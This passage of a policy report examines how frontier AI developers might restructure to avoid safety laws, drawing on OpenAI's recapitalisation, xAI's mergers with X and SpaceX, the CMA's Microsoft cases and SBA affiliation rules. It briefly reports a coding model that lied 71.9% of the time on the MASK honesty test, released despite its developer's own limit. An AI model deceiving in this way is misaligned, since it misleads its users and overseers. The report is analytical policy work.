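Merging an old company's record with a new one's would also work well for AI. Labs would keep Larkfield's history of incidents and violations, and New York and Illinois could apply their higher penalties for repeat offences. The trucking data give some reason to think that a predecessor's record predicts accidents, but AI developers have reported too few incidents to test whether this holds for AI. The stronger reason for keeping the record is that officials can learn from it which safeguards have already failed.

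Checking applicants before granting an exemption should also work in AI, and it would be much easier there. FMCSA's team of six handled about 175 applications a month, whereas an AI regulator might see a handful a year. Before its first large training run, each new frontier developer could answer a few questions under oath: who owns and finances it, where its code and any existing weights came from, whose computers it will use, and whether it has a hiring or supply agreement with another developer.

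FMCSA's experience shows that asking firms about their affiliations is not enough by itself. In 2009 it added six yes-or-no questions about links with other carriers to its safety audits of new firms, but it gave auditors little guidance on what to do with the answers. Florida officers told GAO that the questions weren't much use, because company officers often have legitimate ties to other carriers. Auditors in Pennsylvania worried about flagging a firm merely for leasing another carrier's trucks. An AI questionnaire would have the same problem with cloud contracts, which link nearly every start-up to a large technology company. The law would need to specify which answers make a firm a successor or an affiliate, and which reflect ordinary business.

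A regulator also needs to apply the check to every kind of frontier developer from the start. When FMCSA vetted movers but not freight carriers, 527 movers became freight carriers on paper. If an AI law required the check only for firms that sell models to the public, a new company could call itself an internal research laboratory and start selling later.

The burden on honest newcomers would be small as long as the regulator had a deadline. FMCSA's full vetting could take more than two months, a long wait for a start-up already paying for computers. An AI regulator with few applications should be able to finish in 30 days, and a firm like Marlow could apply while still preparing its data. If the regulator missed the deadline, the firm could start training under the lighter duties, but officials could still reclassify it later if its answers proved false.

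## What AI companies' own restructurings show

OpenAI and xAI have both changed their legal form since 2024, after making public commitments about safety or the public good. OpenAI's main safeguards survived, largely because two state attorneys general could have challenged its plan in court. No official had similar power over xAI, which dropped one commitment through a filing in Nevada and later rewrote another. AI companies' customers also provide some evidence, since Chinese technology groups have bought American AI services through subsidiaries in Singapore.

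### OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up a for-profit business that it controlled. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business and turn it into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

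Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan on 9 October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated too. Former employees and charities petitioned both to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The announcement followed "engagement and prompting" from the two offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

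OpenAI's stated reasons were mostly about money. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) argued that the new structure would help make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a "fully normal company" might raise money more easily, but OpenAI did not want to become one because of its mission (Fortune, 2025).

On 27 October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding, and OpenAI completed the deal the next day. It turned its for-profit limited liability company into a new PBC. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The memorandum includes these terms on safety:

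- On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

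Most of this preserved what OpenAI already had. The committee's powers date from September 2024, and the memorandum describes its right to approve the PBC's safety decisions as matching existing practice. That is still a good result for a restructuring, because the people who could stop a release before the deal could still stop one after a new company took over the business.

### What OpenAI must disclose before it changes again

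The memorandum also requires the nonprofit to give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the nonprofit's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

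California's right to advance notice is stronger than the Federal Trade Commission's order against Twitter, under which notice can arrive two weeks after a deal. But it only gives California time to object and doesn't include a veto. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that the attorneys general of California and Delaware both reserved the right to go to court. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, though its announcement doesn't specify how many days.

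A separate clause requires the nonprofit's written approval before the PBC sells material assets or makes certain other changes. It covers different transactions from the notice clause, so some of Larkfield's five moves would need the nonprofit's approval but not notice to California. The table applies both clauses to OpenAI.

| If OpenAI made this move | Nonprofit must approve | California gets 21 days' notice |
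|---|---|---|
| A: senior researchers leave and found a rival | No | No |
| B: it gives shareholders a new company containing the training unit | Unclear, since a spin-off is not an ordinary sale | Only if control of the PBC also changes |
| C: it sells the weights of its main model | Yes, if they are material assets | Only if control of the PBC also changes |
| D: it pools training with other firms | Probably not | No |
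| E: it puts a new parent above the PBC | Probably | Yes, if control passes to the parent |

Move B exposes the largest gap. The safety committee oversees the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates", so it would have no authority over a spin-off the nonprofit didn't control. The nonprofit's board could insist on the same rights in the new company, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. Adding spin-offs and asset sales to the notice clause would fix this.

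Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the boards gives this objection some support, since the terms require only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the PBC's board, and allowed a year to arrange the second. Page Hedley, a former employee who had urged the attorneys general to block the deal, still saw the mission-only rule and the committee's power to stop releases as "silver linings".

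Few other developers could expect the same scrutiny. The two attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI's nonprofit held charitable assets, and a developer that started as an ordinary company has no such assets. The deal also provides little evidence about how a restructuring affects duties under safety statutes, because SB 53 was not yet in force.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

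Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation. Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, as The Decoder explained at the time.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays CNBC's account of the state filings. The company announced no reason and did not answer reporters' questions. It had never published an impact report, according to a summary of CNBC's story on Dailymotion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the watchdog group that found the filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it.

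Hardly anyone noticed for a year that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation. In May 2025, Musk's own lawyer still described it as one in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and news coverage of OpenAI's restructuring that month listed xAI among the companies with that form.

Losing the status probably did little harm to safety, since it required an assessment and a report but set no rules for testing or releasing models. The episode is more useful as a comparison with OpenAI, because xAI ended its duty while remaining the same legal entity, without a spin-off, sale or new company. A promise in a company's founding documents lasts only as long as the people who can amend them want it to, unless someone outside the company has a right to be notified or to object.

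### The mergers with X and SpaceX

On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, in an all-share deal worth $33 billion, and took on $12 billion of X's debt. Musk controlled both companies and said the reason for the deal was that their "futures are intertwined", according to Fortune (2026).

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk said the purpose was to put data centres in space, as Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) set out two steps:

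1. A temporary SpaceX subsidiary merged into xAI's holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., which survived as a subsidiary of SpaceX.
2. X.AI Holdings Corp. then merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The old corporation ceased to exist.

People familiar with the deal gave further reasons in Reuters' *Exclusive-The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). The structure let xAI's shareholders defer tax and avoided early repayment of billions of dollars of debt. Keeping xAI as a separate subsidiary also protected SpaceX from xAI's liabilities. Neither company commented. Lawyers told Reuters that the structure is common.

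California's safety law had been in force for a month by then, but the merger gave xAI no obvious way to escape its duties under the law. In a merger, the surviving company takes on the obligations of the one that disappears, unlike the buyer in an ordinary asset sale. So the duties would have passed to X.AI Holdings LLC even if the old corporation had been the developer.

The size test didn't give xAI a way to avoid its obligations either. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as transactions between businesses under common control. That is an accounting description, but it makes it hard to argue that SpaceX and xAI weren't already affiliates under SB 53. If they were, SpaceX's revenue counted towards xAI's size both before and after the merger.

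SpaceX appears to have expected the duties to continue. Its first public filing listed the California and New York laws among the regulatory risks facing its xAI subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). But the merger did not make SpaceX a frontier developer, so, like Larkfield Holdings, it is not required to have its own framework.

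### Which company publishes the framework

In May 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would be SpaceX's. Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means* interpreted this as tidying up before SpaceX sold shares to the public. That would have been Larkfield's Move E, in which a parent takes over a regulated business and closes the company that had the duties.

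The later documents point to a change of name instead:

- **30 June:** A new safety framework came from "xAI LLC".
- **7 July:** The company's account on X announced that it was now SpaceXAI, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.
- **14 July:** SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC.
- **12 August:** SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, named the provider as SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC".

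The framework belongs to the subsidiary now called SpacexAI LLC, not to its parent, SpaceX. A company that changes its name is still the same legal person, so its duties and record continue. If Musk had carried out his plan literally, by closing the subsidiary and having SpaceX begin the next training run itself, SpaceX could have written a new framework without justifying the changes. Regulators should therefore track developers by their registration numbers and check what happened to the company rather than rely on what its owner says online.

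SpaceX acquired Cursor, a coding start-up. SpaceX's AI business trained Grok 4.5 "alongside Cursor", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the model card presents it as a joint model family. The framework covers models from xAI LLC. Cursor might also be a frontier developer if its engineers ran part of the training, but probably not if it supplied only data.

### A framework with fewer numbers

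The company kept its duty to have a framework, but the framework's contents changed. xAI's (2025) version of 30 December, a month before the SpaceX merger, stated that it complied with California's act and set two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure contradict the answers they otherwise give.

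xAI's June framework (2026) contains neither number. Under it, the company will release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable" after its evaluations. That standard is much harder for a regulator to enforce. A model that answered 3 in 20 restricted questions would clearly fail the December test, but under the June framework the company could weigh that result against its other safeguards and still approve the release.

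Other parts of the June version are stronger. It adds harmful manipulation as a major risk and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. Its security goal covers government-backed attackers, while the December version promised protection only against thieves without government backing. The June version also borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August. The rewrite is therefore more likely a response to European regulation than to the merger. xAI could have made the same changes without merging, as long as it published and justified them.

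Even the numerical limits did not settle every dispute. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI adopted the MASK limit in August 2025 and a week later released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If a successor rule applied such a framework to a new company, the dispute over which models it covers would remain.

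### Buying American AI through Singapore

A company can also use a subsidiary to obtain AI services that it might find harder to buy directly. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the Financial Times reported in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's list of companies with likely ties to China's military. That list limits what the Defense Department may buy but doesn't stop American companies from selling AI services to the parents' subsidiaries.

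The sales were therefore legal, and both sellers defended their policies. Google said it allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, and it had suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from Claude. Real subsidiaries pose a different problem from fake accounts, because a seller can know who owns a subsidiary and still be free to serve it.

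These cases involve customers, so they are weak evidence of whether developers would avoid safety duties in the same way. The Singapore companies may also exist for ordinary business reasons. The spyware market is a closer comparison because the sellers themselves moved. An Atlantic Council study of that market from 1992 to 2024 found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to get around export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports.

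The think tank recommends regulating whole networks of subsidiaries, resellers and investors. It would also track the officers and owners of restricted companies when they move to new ones. That could work for a short list of companies already under restrictions, but it would be a poor rule for AI safety law, since it would treat Marlow's founders as suspects merely for having worked at Larkfield.

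### The export rule for half-owned companies

The United States has written a rule for subsidiaries of this kind. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Before September 2025, a subsidiary that was not itself on the list could usually buy these goods without a licence. That month the department issued the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50 percent rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies.

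The rule counts ownership through each link of a chain and adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If a listed company owns 50% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, the rule covers the third company, even though the listed company has only a 25% economic interest in it. The rule also covers a firm in which two listed companies hold 30% and 20%. A 49% stake does not trigger the restriction automatically, but the exporter should treat a stake that large as a warning sign. The rule applies without proof that the owners formed the company to avoid the list.

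As part of a trade truce with China, the department suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 through 9 November 2026. The rule applies again now unless the department extended the suspension. Even in force, it would not by itself cover the Singapore subsidiaries, because it is based on the Entity List and a few similar lists, not the Pentagon's list.

Without the Affiliates Rule, officials have to add companies to the Entity List one at a time. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, along with six other Southeast Asian companies, as Lau and colleagues report. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and Commerce agents had investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A week before the listing, the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers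 from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The restrictions on Megaspeed also cover any company it half owns if the Affiliates Rule is in force; otherwise, officials may have to find and list each one.

An ownership rule like this would make it easy to decide whether an AI developer's subsidiaries count as part of its group. But like the other ownership tests, it would fail to cover Larkfield Labs after a spin-off to thousands of shareholders. The suspension is another reason for caution, because a rule that an agency can pause during trade talks gives less lasting protection than one in a statute.

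### Has any developer restructured to avoid a safety law?

Neither OpenAI's recapitalisation nor xAI's reorganisations are documented cases of a developer changing its structure to avoid an AI safety law. OpenAI's recapitalisation, xAI's change of status and xAI's merger with X were all completed before any such law took effect. xAI's merger with SpaceX came later, but xAI kept publishing a framework, and SpaceX, its new parent, told investors that the safety laws applied.

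Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, lists several alleged breaches, none of which involves a change of company. OpenAI released a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require, and said the wording was ambiguous. Google released an upgraded reasoning mode without publishing a new risk evaluation. It said the earlier model's evaluation applied and that it had run further tests.

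Anthropic instead published a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 came into force. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the company's existing voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed from the voluntary policy a commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher is a critic of these companies, but the examples suggest why a developer might not bother to restructure. Under current state law, writing a modest framework or weakening an ambitious one is far cheaper than splitting the company.

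Finding no evasion so far would be weak evidence that companies won't try it, because SB 53 has applied for only eleven months. Suppose ten large developers each have a 5% chance per year of restructuring to escape the law. Several would probably do so within a decade, but the chance of seeing no cases in the first eleven months would still be 0.95^(10 × 11/12), or about 62%.

The incentives have also been weak, because California's fines are small and no state requires an outside audit before 2028.

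Motives would be hard to establish in any case. The SpaceX merger had at least four plausible purposes, including lower taxes and protection from lawsuits. A company with that many reasons to restructure could cite those and leave out any wish to avoid safety obligations. Public filings may also omit relevant facts. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that an investor group complained that SpaceX's prospectus did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger.

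The details of a deal would be better evidence. A regulator might find board papers that discuss the audit, or a spin-off timed so that the new company has no revenue in the year that counts. It could also check whether the company's stated reason required the terms of the separation. If Larkfield said it needed a separate company to attract investors, that would explain why Labs issued new shares, but not why Labs sold its model only to Larkfield for $16 million a year.

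## Can regulators recognise control without ownership?

One company can direct another without owning any of it. Larkfield might hold no shares in Marlow, the start-up that its former researchers founded, and still supply most of Marlow's money, computers and customers. A test based on share ownership would treat Marlow as independent. Competition authorities have examined arrangements like this among the leading AI developers. The US Small Business Administration, which decides which firms count as small, has written detailed rules about control without ownership.

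### How Microsoft took on Inflection's team

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The start-up trained its own models and ran Pi, a chatbot designed as a friendly companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues. Almost the whole team eventually moved to Microsoft, but Microsoft did not buy Inflection. This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and recruits its key staff.

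Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes five parts to the deal:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff and put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It made another payment in return for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring.
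- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
- It agreed to lend some of the engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. Inflection kept its technology, Pi and Pi's users. It appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to save computing power. The CMA removed the sums involved from its published decision, but press reports put the total at about $650 million.

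Later deals have divided companies in other ways. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days.

SpaceX hired from Cursor and rented computers to it before buying it. Two of Cursor's senior engineering leaders joined xAI in February 2026, and by April Cursor was renting tens of thousands of xAI's chips to train its newest model, according to The American Bazaar. SpaceX then announced that later in the year it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for its work. It chose to buy, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. In the months between the announcement and the purchase, SpaceX owned none of Cursor but supplied its computers and had the right to acquire it.

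Suppose Marlow made an Inflection-style deal with Larkfield. Larkfield would still be the company that "has trained" a frontier model, so it would keep its duties under California's law. But the people who understood the model's weaknesses would work for Marlow, which would have no framework.

### A merger in which nobody bought a company

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" stop being distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, whichever company carries them out. Buying equipment or hiring people separately on the open market doesn't count. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had acquired something that was already working as a business and could continue inside Microsoft.

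Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. It said that each employee had chosen to resign and that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting. It also said that the licence was meant to prevent lawsuits, that Inflection still controlled Pi, and that the new staff were working on Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot.

The CMA disagreed. The promise not to sue had to be in place before Microsoft made the job offers, so the hiring was part of an arrangement between the two companies. The staff arrived as a team with shared projects and ways of working, and continued to develop AI products for consumers. The CMA said acquiring such a team could be enough by itself, because AI technology goes out of date quickly without the people who develop it. The CMA therefore didn't need to rely on the computing clusters.

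On 4 September 2024, less than six months after the announcement, the CMA decided that the deal was a merger. It also cleared the deal, because Pi had few users and competitors did not see the chatbot as much of a threat.

The decision is good evidence that a regulator can recognise the transfer of a business even when no shares are transferred. But the CMA only had to find that there "is or may be" a merger, and the immediate consequence was a review. A safety law that imposed an audit and fines on the same evidence would need a higher standard of proof.

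The payment for the promise not to sue may be the most useful clue for AI regulators. A company that hires a rival's staff doesn't usually pay the rival to accept their departure. A regulator that found such a payment between Marlow and Larkfield would have reason to doubt that a dozen people had simply resigned.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA recognises three levels of control. A company can have a controlling interest in another, usually through votes. It has de facto control if it can determine the other's policy in practice, and material influence if it can only affect that policy. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) considers whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control.

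The CMA opened the case after a dispute over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it publicly. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, and Microsoft offered to employ any who did. Altman was back in his job by the evening of 21 November, and most of the board was soon replaced.

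After reading internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had also put pressure on the board.

The wider relationship was harder to judge. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion but could not appoint a director. It had an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and for years it was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. The CMA found that Microsoft could use this supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Yet OpenAI developed its models independently, raised money from other investors and made a deal with Apple.

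In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive arrangement. Microsoft would get the first chance to supply most new computing capacity, and OpenAI could buy elsewhere if Microsoft did not provide it. On 5 March the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but not de facto control, so it had no power to review the partnership further. It gave particular weight to the January changes.

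Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a campaign group, called the outcome a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Outsiders can't easily test that accusation, because the published decision omits many contract terms. But the decision shows that companies can change their relationship during an investigation, and that the change can affect the result.

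The case also shows the problem with checking too early and only once. The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time the partnership mattered, the deadline for reviewing how Microsoft first acquired influence over OpenAI had passed. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it checked Marlow's independence only at registration and Larkfield became Marlow's main supplier a year later.

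Not every partnership gives the larger firm influence. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral, a French AI developer.

An AI law could require less control to count a backer's revenue towards a firm's size than to impose duties on the backer. In the Inflection case, the CMA similarly counted ChatGPT's users as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Under this approach, Larkfield's revenue could count towards Marlow's size if Larkfield had material influence over Marlow, but Larkfield would owe duties for Marlow's model only if it directed the model's training or release.

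The law would also have to specify what kind of policy matters. The CMA was interested in how OpenAI behaved in the market, but a safety regulator would care more about who decides what to train, which tests a model must pass and when to release it. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how much to spend on safety. If so, Microsoft's power over OpenAI's sales was weak evidence that Microsoft should be responsible for OpenAI's safety framework.

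### What investors receive besides shares

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about their AI partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, covers three partnerships and gives these publicly reported figures:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
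|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment after Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call it circular spending when much of an investor's money comes back as payment for its computers. Suppose Larkfield invests $300 million in Marlow, and Marlow agrees to spend $250 million of it on Larkfield's computers, leaving only $50 million to spend as it likes. Larkfield has chosen how Marlow will spend most of the investment, even though it looks like ordinary outside funding.

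Some partnerships also let the investor advise the developer or hear about important decisions in advance. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for part of 2024. Hoffman, Inflection's co-founder, had earlier sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. Amazon and Google had non-voting shares in Anthropic, so a test that counted votes would count none for either company.

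Exclusivity terms can affect when a developer releases a model. In at least one partnership, the developer could not offer a new model through its own service until the model was also available on the partner's cloud. Such a term lets the partner delay a release but not force one, which is far less than control over safety. A contract that required the developer to deliver a finished model by a fixed date would be more worrying, because the developer might have to choose between cutting its tests short and breaking the contract.

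The investors could also learn how the developers built their models. One investor described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. If Larkfield had similar access to Marlow's training methods, Marlow could do research for Larkfield's next model while still counting as small under the law.

The staff report often does not name the partnership a term comes from, relies mainly on documents from before October 2024, and does not assess whether any company broke the law. But it establishes that investors use contracts to obtain some forms of influence that a list of shareholders would not reveal.

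### Who trained a model on someone else's computers?

In a compute-sharing arrangement, one firm trains or runs models on another's computers, or several firms pool their machines. The state laws regulate whoever "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. More than one firm might fit that description if, for example, one owns the cluster, another writes the training code and starts the run, and a third pays.

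Marlow is the clearest case, because starting and managing the run is what most people mean by training a model. The other two firms' positions depend on what else they do:

| Firm | Probably not a developer if it only | More likely a developer if it also |
|---|---|---|
| Corran | Rents out the cluster and keeps it working | Has its engineers manage the run or change the training |
| Larkfield | Lends or invests the money | Orders the model, sets its goals or decides whether to continue the run |

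A regulator could use ordinary records to settle many disputes over who controlled a training run. Access logs would show whose staff could start, change and stop it. Emails and budget approvals would show who decided to continue after a poor result, and the contract would state who received the weights. Ownership of the chips is weaker evidence, since cloud companies rent their chips to thousands of unrelated customers.

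In one real example, SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to let Anthropic use computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, its data centres in Memphis. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

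SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II when it made the agreement with Anthropic. Nothing in the published terms suggests that either company took part in the other's training, so two developers can use the same data centre without being partners in a model. On those terms, SpaceX would be the landlord and Anthropic would be the developer of anything it trained there.

A company that rents computers to an AI developer still has some power over it. A developer that lost its computers in the middle of a training run might have to stop, and 90 days is a short time to replace a large cluster. Elon Musk also wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. According to Fortune (2026), the companies' formal press release did not mention such a right. If the contract contains one, SpaceX could interrupt a competitor's work on safety grounds, but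 it could not decide what the competitor trained.

This power matters more when the tenant has fewer alternatives. Anthropic also has Amazon and Google as suppliers, while a start-up like Marlow might have only one. If Larkfield owned Marlow's only cluster and could withdraw it at 90 days' notice, Marlow's managers would find it hard to refuse a request from Larkfield, even if the contract didn't require them to comply.

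Public accounts of the deal also conflict. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk later described it as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computers back. But the prospectus did not mention a six-month lease, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. A regulator trying to measure a tenant's dependence would need to read the contract.

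### How the Small Business Administration judges independence

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) decides which firms are small enough for certain government contracts and loans. It counts the revenue or staff of a firm's affiliates along with the firm's own, much as the state AI laws do with revenue, but it defines affiliation in far more detail. Under the rules in eCFR's *How does SBA determine affiliation?*, the power to control a company counts even if nobody uses it. The power to block decisions can also count, but a minority investor can have a veto over a sale, a merger or bankruptcy without becoming an affiliate, because such vetoes only protect its investment.

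Several of the SBA's tests would settle cases that the AI laws leave open:

- If a few shareholders have roughly equal stakes that are large compared with everyone else's, the SBA presumes that each of them controls the company. Larkfield's three founders, with 20% of the votes each, would therefore make Larkfield and Larkfield Labs affiliates.
- If nobody holds a large block, the SBA treats the board and chief executive as in control. Larkfield and Labs could be affiliates even with thousands of shareholders, as long as the same people ran both.
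- The SBA generally treats an option to buy shares as if the holder had already used it. An option like SpaceX's over Cursor could make two companies affiliates before any purchase, unless the conditions attached to it made a purchase very unlikely.
- If a firm gets at least 70% of its revenue from one customer over three years, the SBA may presume that it depends on that customer.

The 70% test seems well suited to Labs, which could keep its revenue low by selling only to Larkfield. But a firm can rebut the presumption by showing that it is new and has had time to win only a few contracts. In the SBA's example, a nine-month-old firm gets $900,000 of its $1.1 million in contracts from one customer, or 82%, and still counts as independent. This exception is fair to a builder with its first big client, but it could let Labs avoid the presumption in its first year, when its own revenue is least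 likely to make it count as large.

The SBA has another test for new firms, the "newly organized concern" rule. It is meant to stop a large business from setting up a spin-off to perform contracts as a small one, according to SmallGovCon's *SBA OHA Explains “Key Employee” for Affiliation Purposes*. The rule has four conditions:

1. Current or former officers, directors, main shareholders or key employees of one firm organise a new firm.
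2. The new firm works in the same industry or a related one.
3. These people also hold important positions in the new firm or are its main shareholders.
4. The old firm gives the new one contracts, money, technical help, facilities or certain guarantees, or will do so.

If all four are true, the SBA is likely to treat the firms as affiliates, according to The National Law Review. The new firm can rebut this by showing a "clear line of fracture" between them. The rule doesn't require the old firm to own any of the new one, so it could cover Labs after a spin-off to thousands of unconnected shareholders, provided that Larkfield's research leaders set up Labs and Larkfield kept helping it.

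The rule has a gap for large companies. SmallGovCon's *Newly Organized Concern Affiliation* discusses an appeal by Metis, a firm connected with a former manager at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton who had managed ten employees and $40 million of business there. SmallGovCon reads the decision to mean that a "key employee" must have influence over the entire company. Larkfield's head of research would probably qualify, since Larkfield's main business is AI. The head of an AI laboratory inside a company with 200,000 employees might not. The test in an AI law should therefore be whether the person had a major role in the company's frontier AI work.

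### Two versions of Move A

Suppose first that Larkfield's head of research and a dozen senior colleagues resign and found Marlow with $700 million from outside investors. They rent computers from a cloud company with no connection to Larkfield, write new code and find their own customers. The first three SBA conditions are probably met, but the fourth is not, because Larkfield gives Marlow nothing. Marlow is therefore independent, and under the state laws it would not need a framework until its own revenue made it large.

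Now suppose the same people leave with Larkfield's support. Larkfield transfers customer contracts worth $300 million a year to Marlow, licenses its model weights to Marlow and reserves part of its cluster for Marlow's training. Larkfield owns no shares in Marlow, but all four conditions are true. Marlow would struggle to show a clear line of fracture while it depended on Larkfield for its customers, technology and computers.

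If a state adopted the SBA rule, Larkfield's $2 billion would count towards Marlow's size, and Marlow would be a large frontier developer from the start of its first frontier run in September 2027. If the state counted only Marlow's own revenue, Marlow would stay small until at least January 2028, and probably longer. New York's AI office could try to adopt such a rule, although a company might argue that the word "control" in the statute is too narrow to allow it.

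The SBA rule would not make Marlow responsible for the licensed model straight away. It affects how a firm's size is counted, and a firm that only runs someone else's model may not be a frontier developer, whatever its size. A successor rule based on the transfer of weights would cover the first months.

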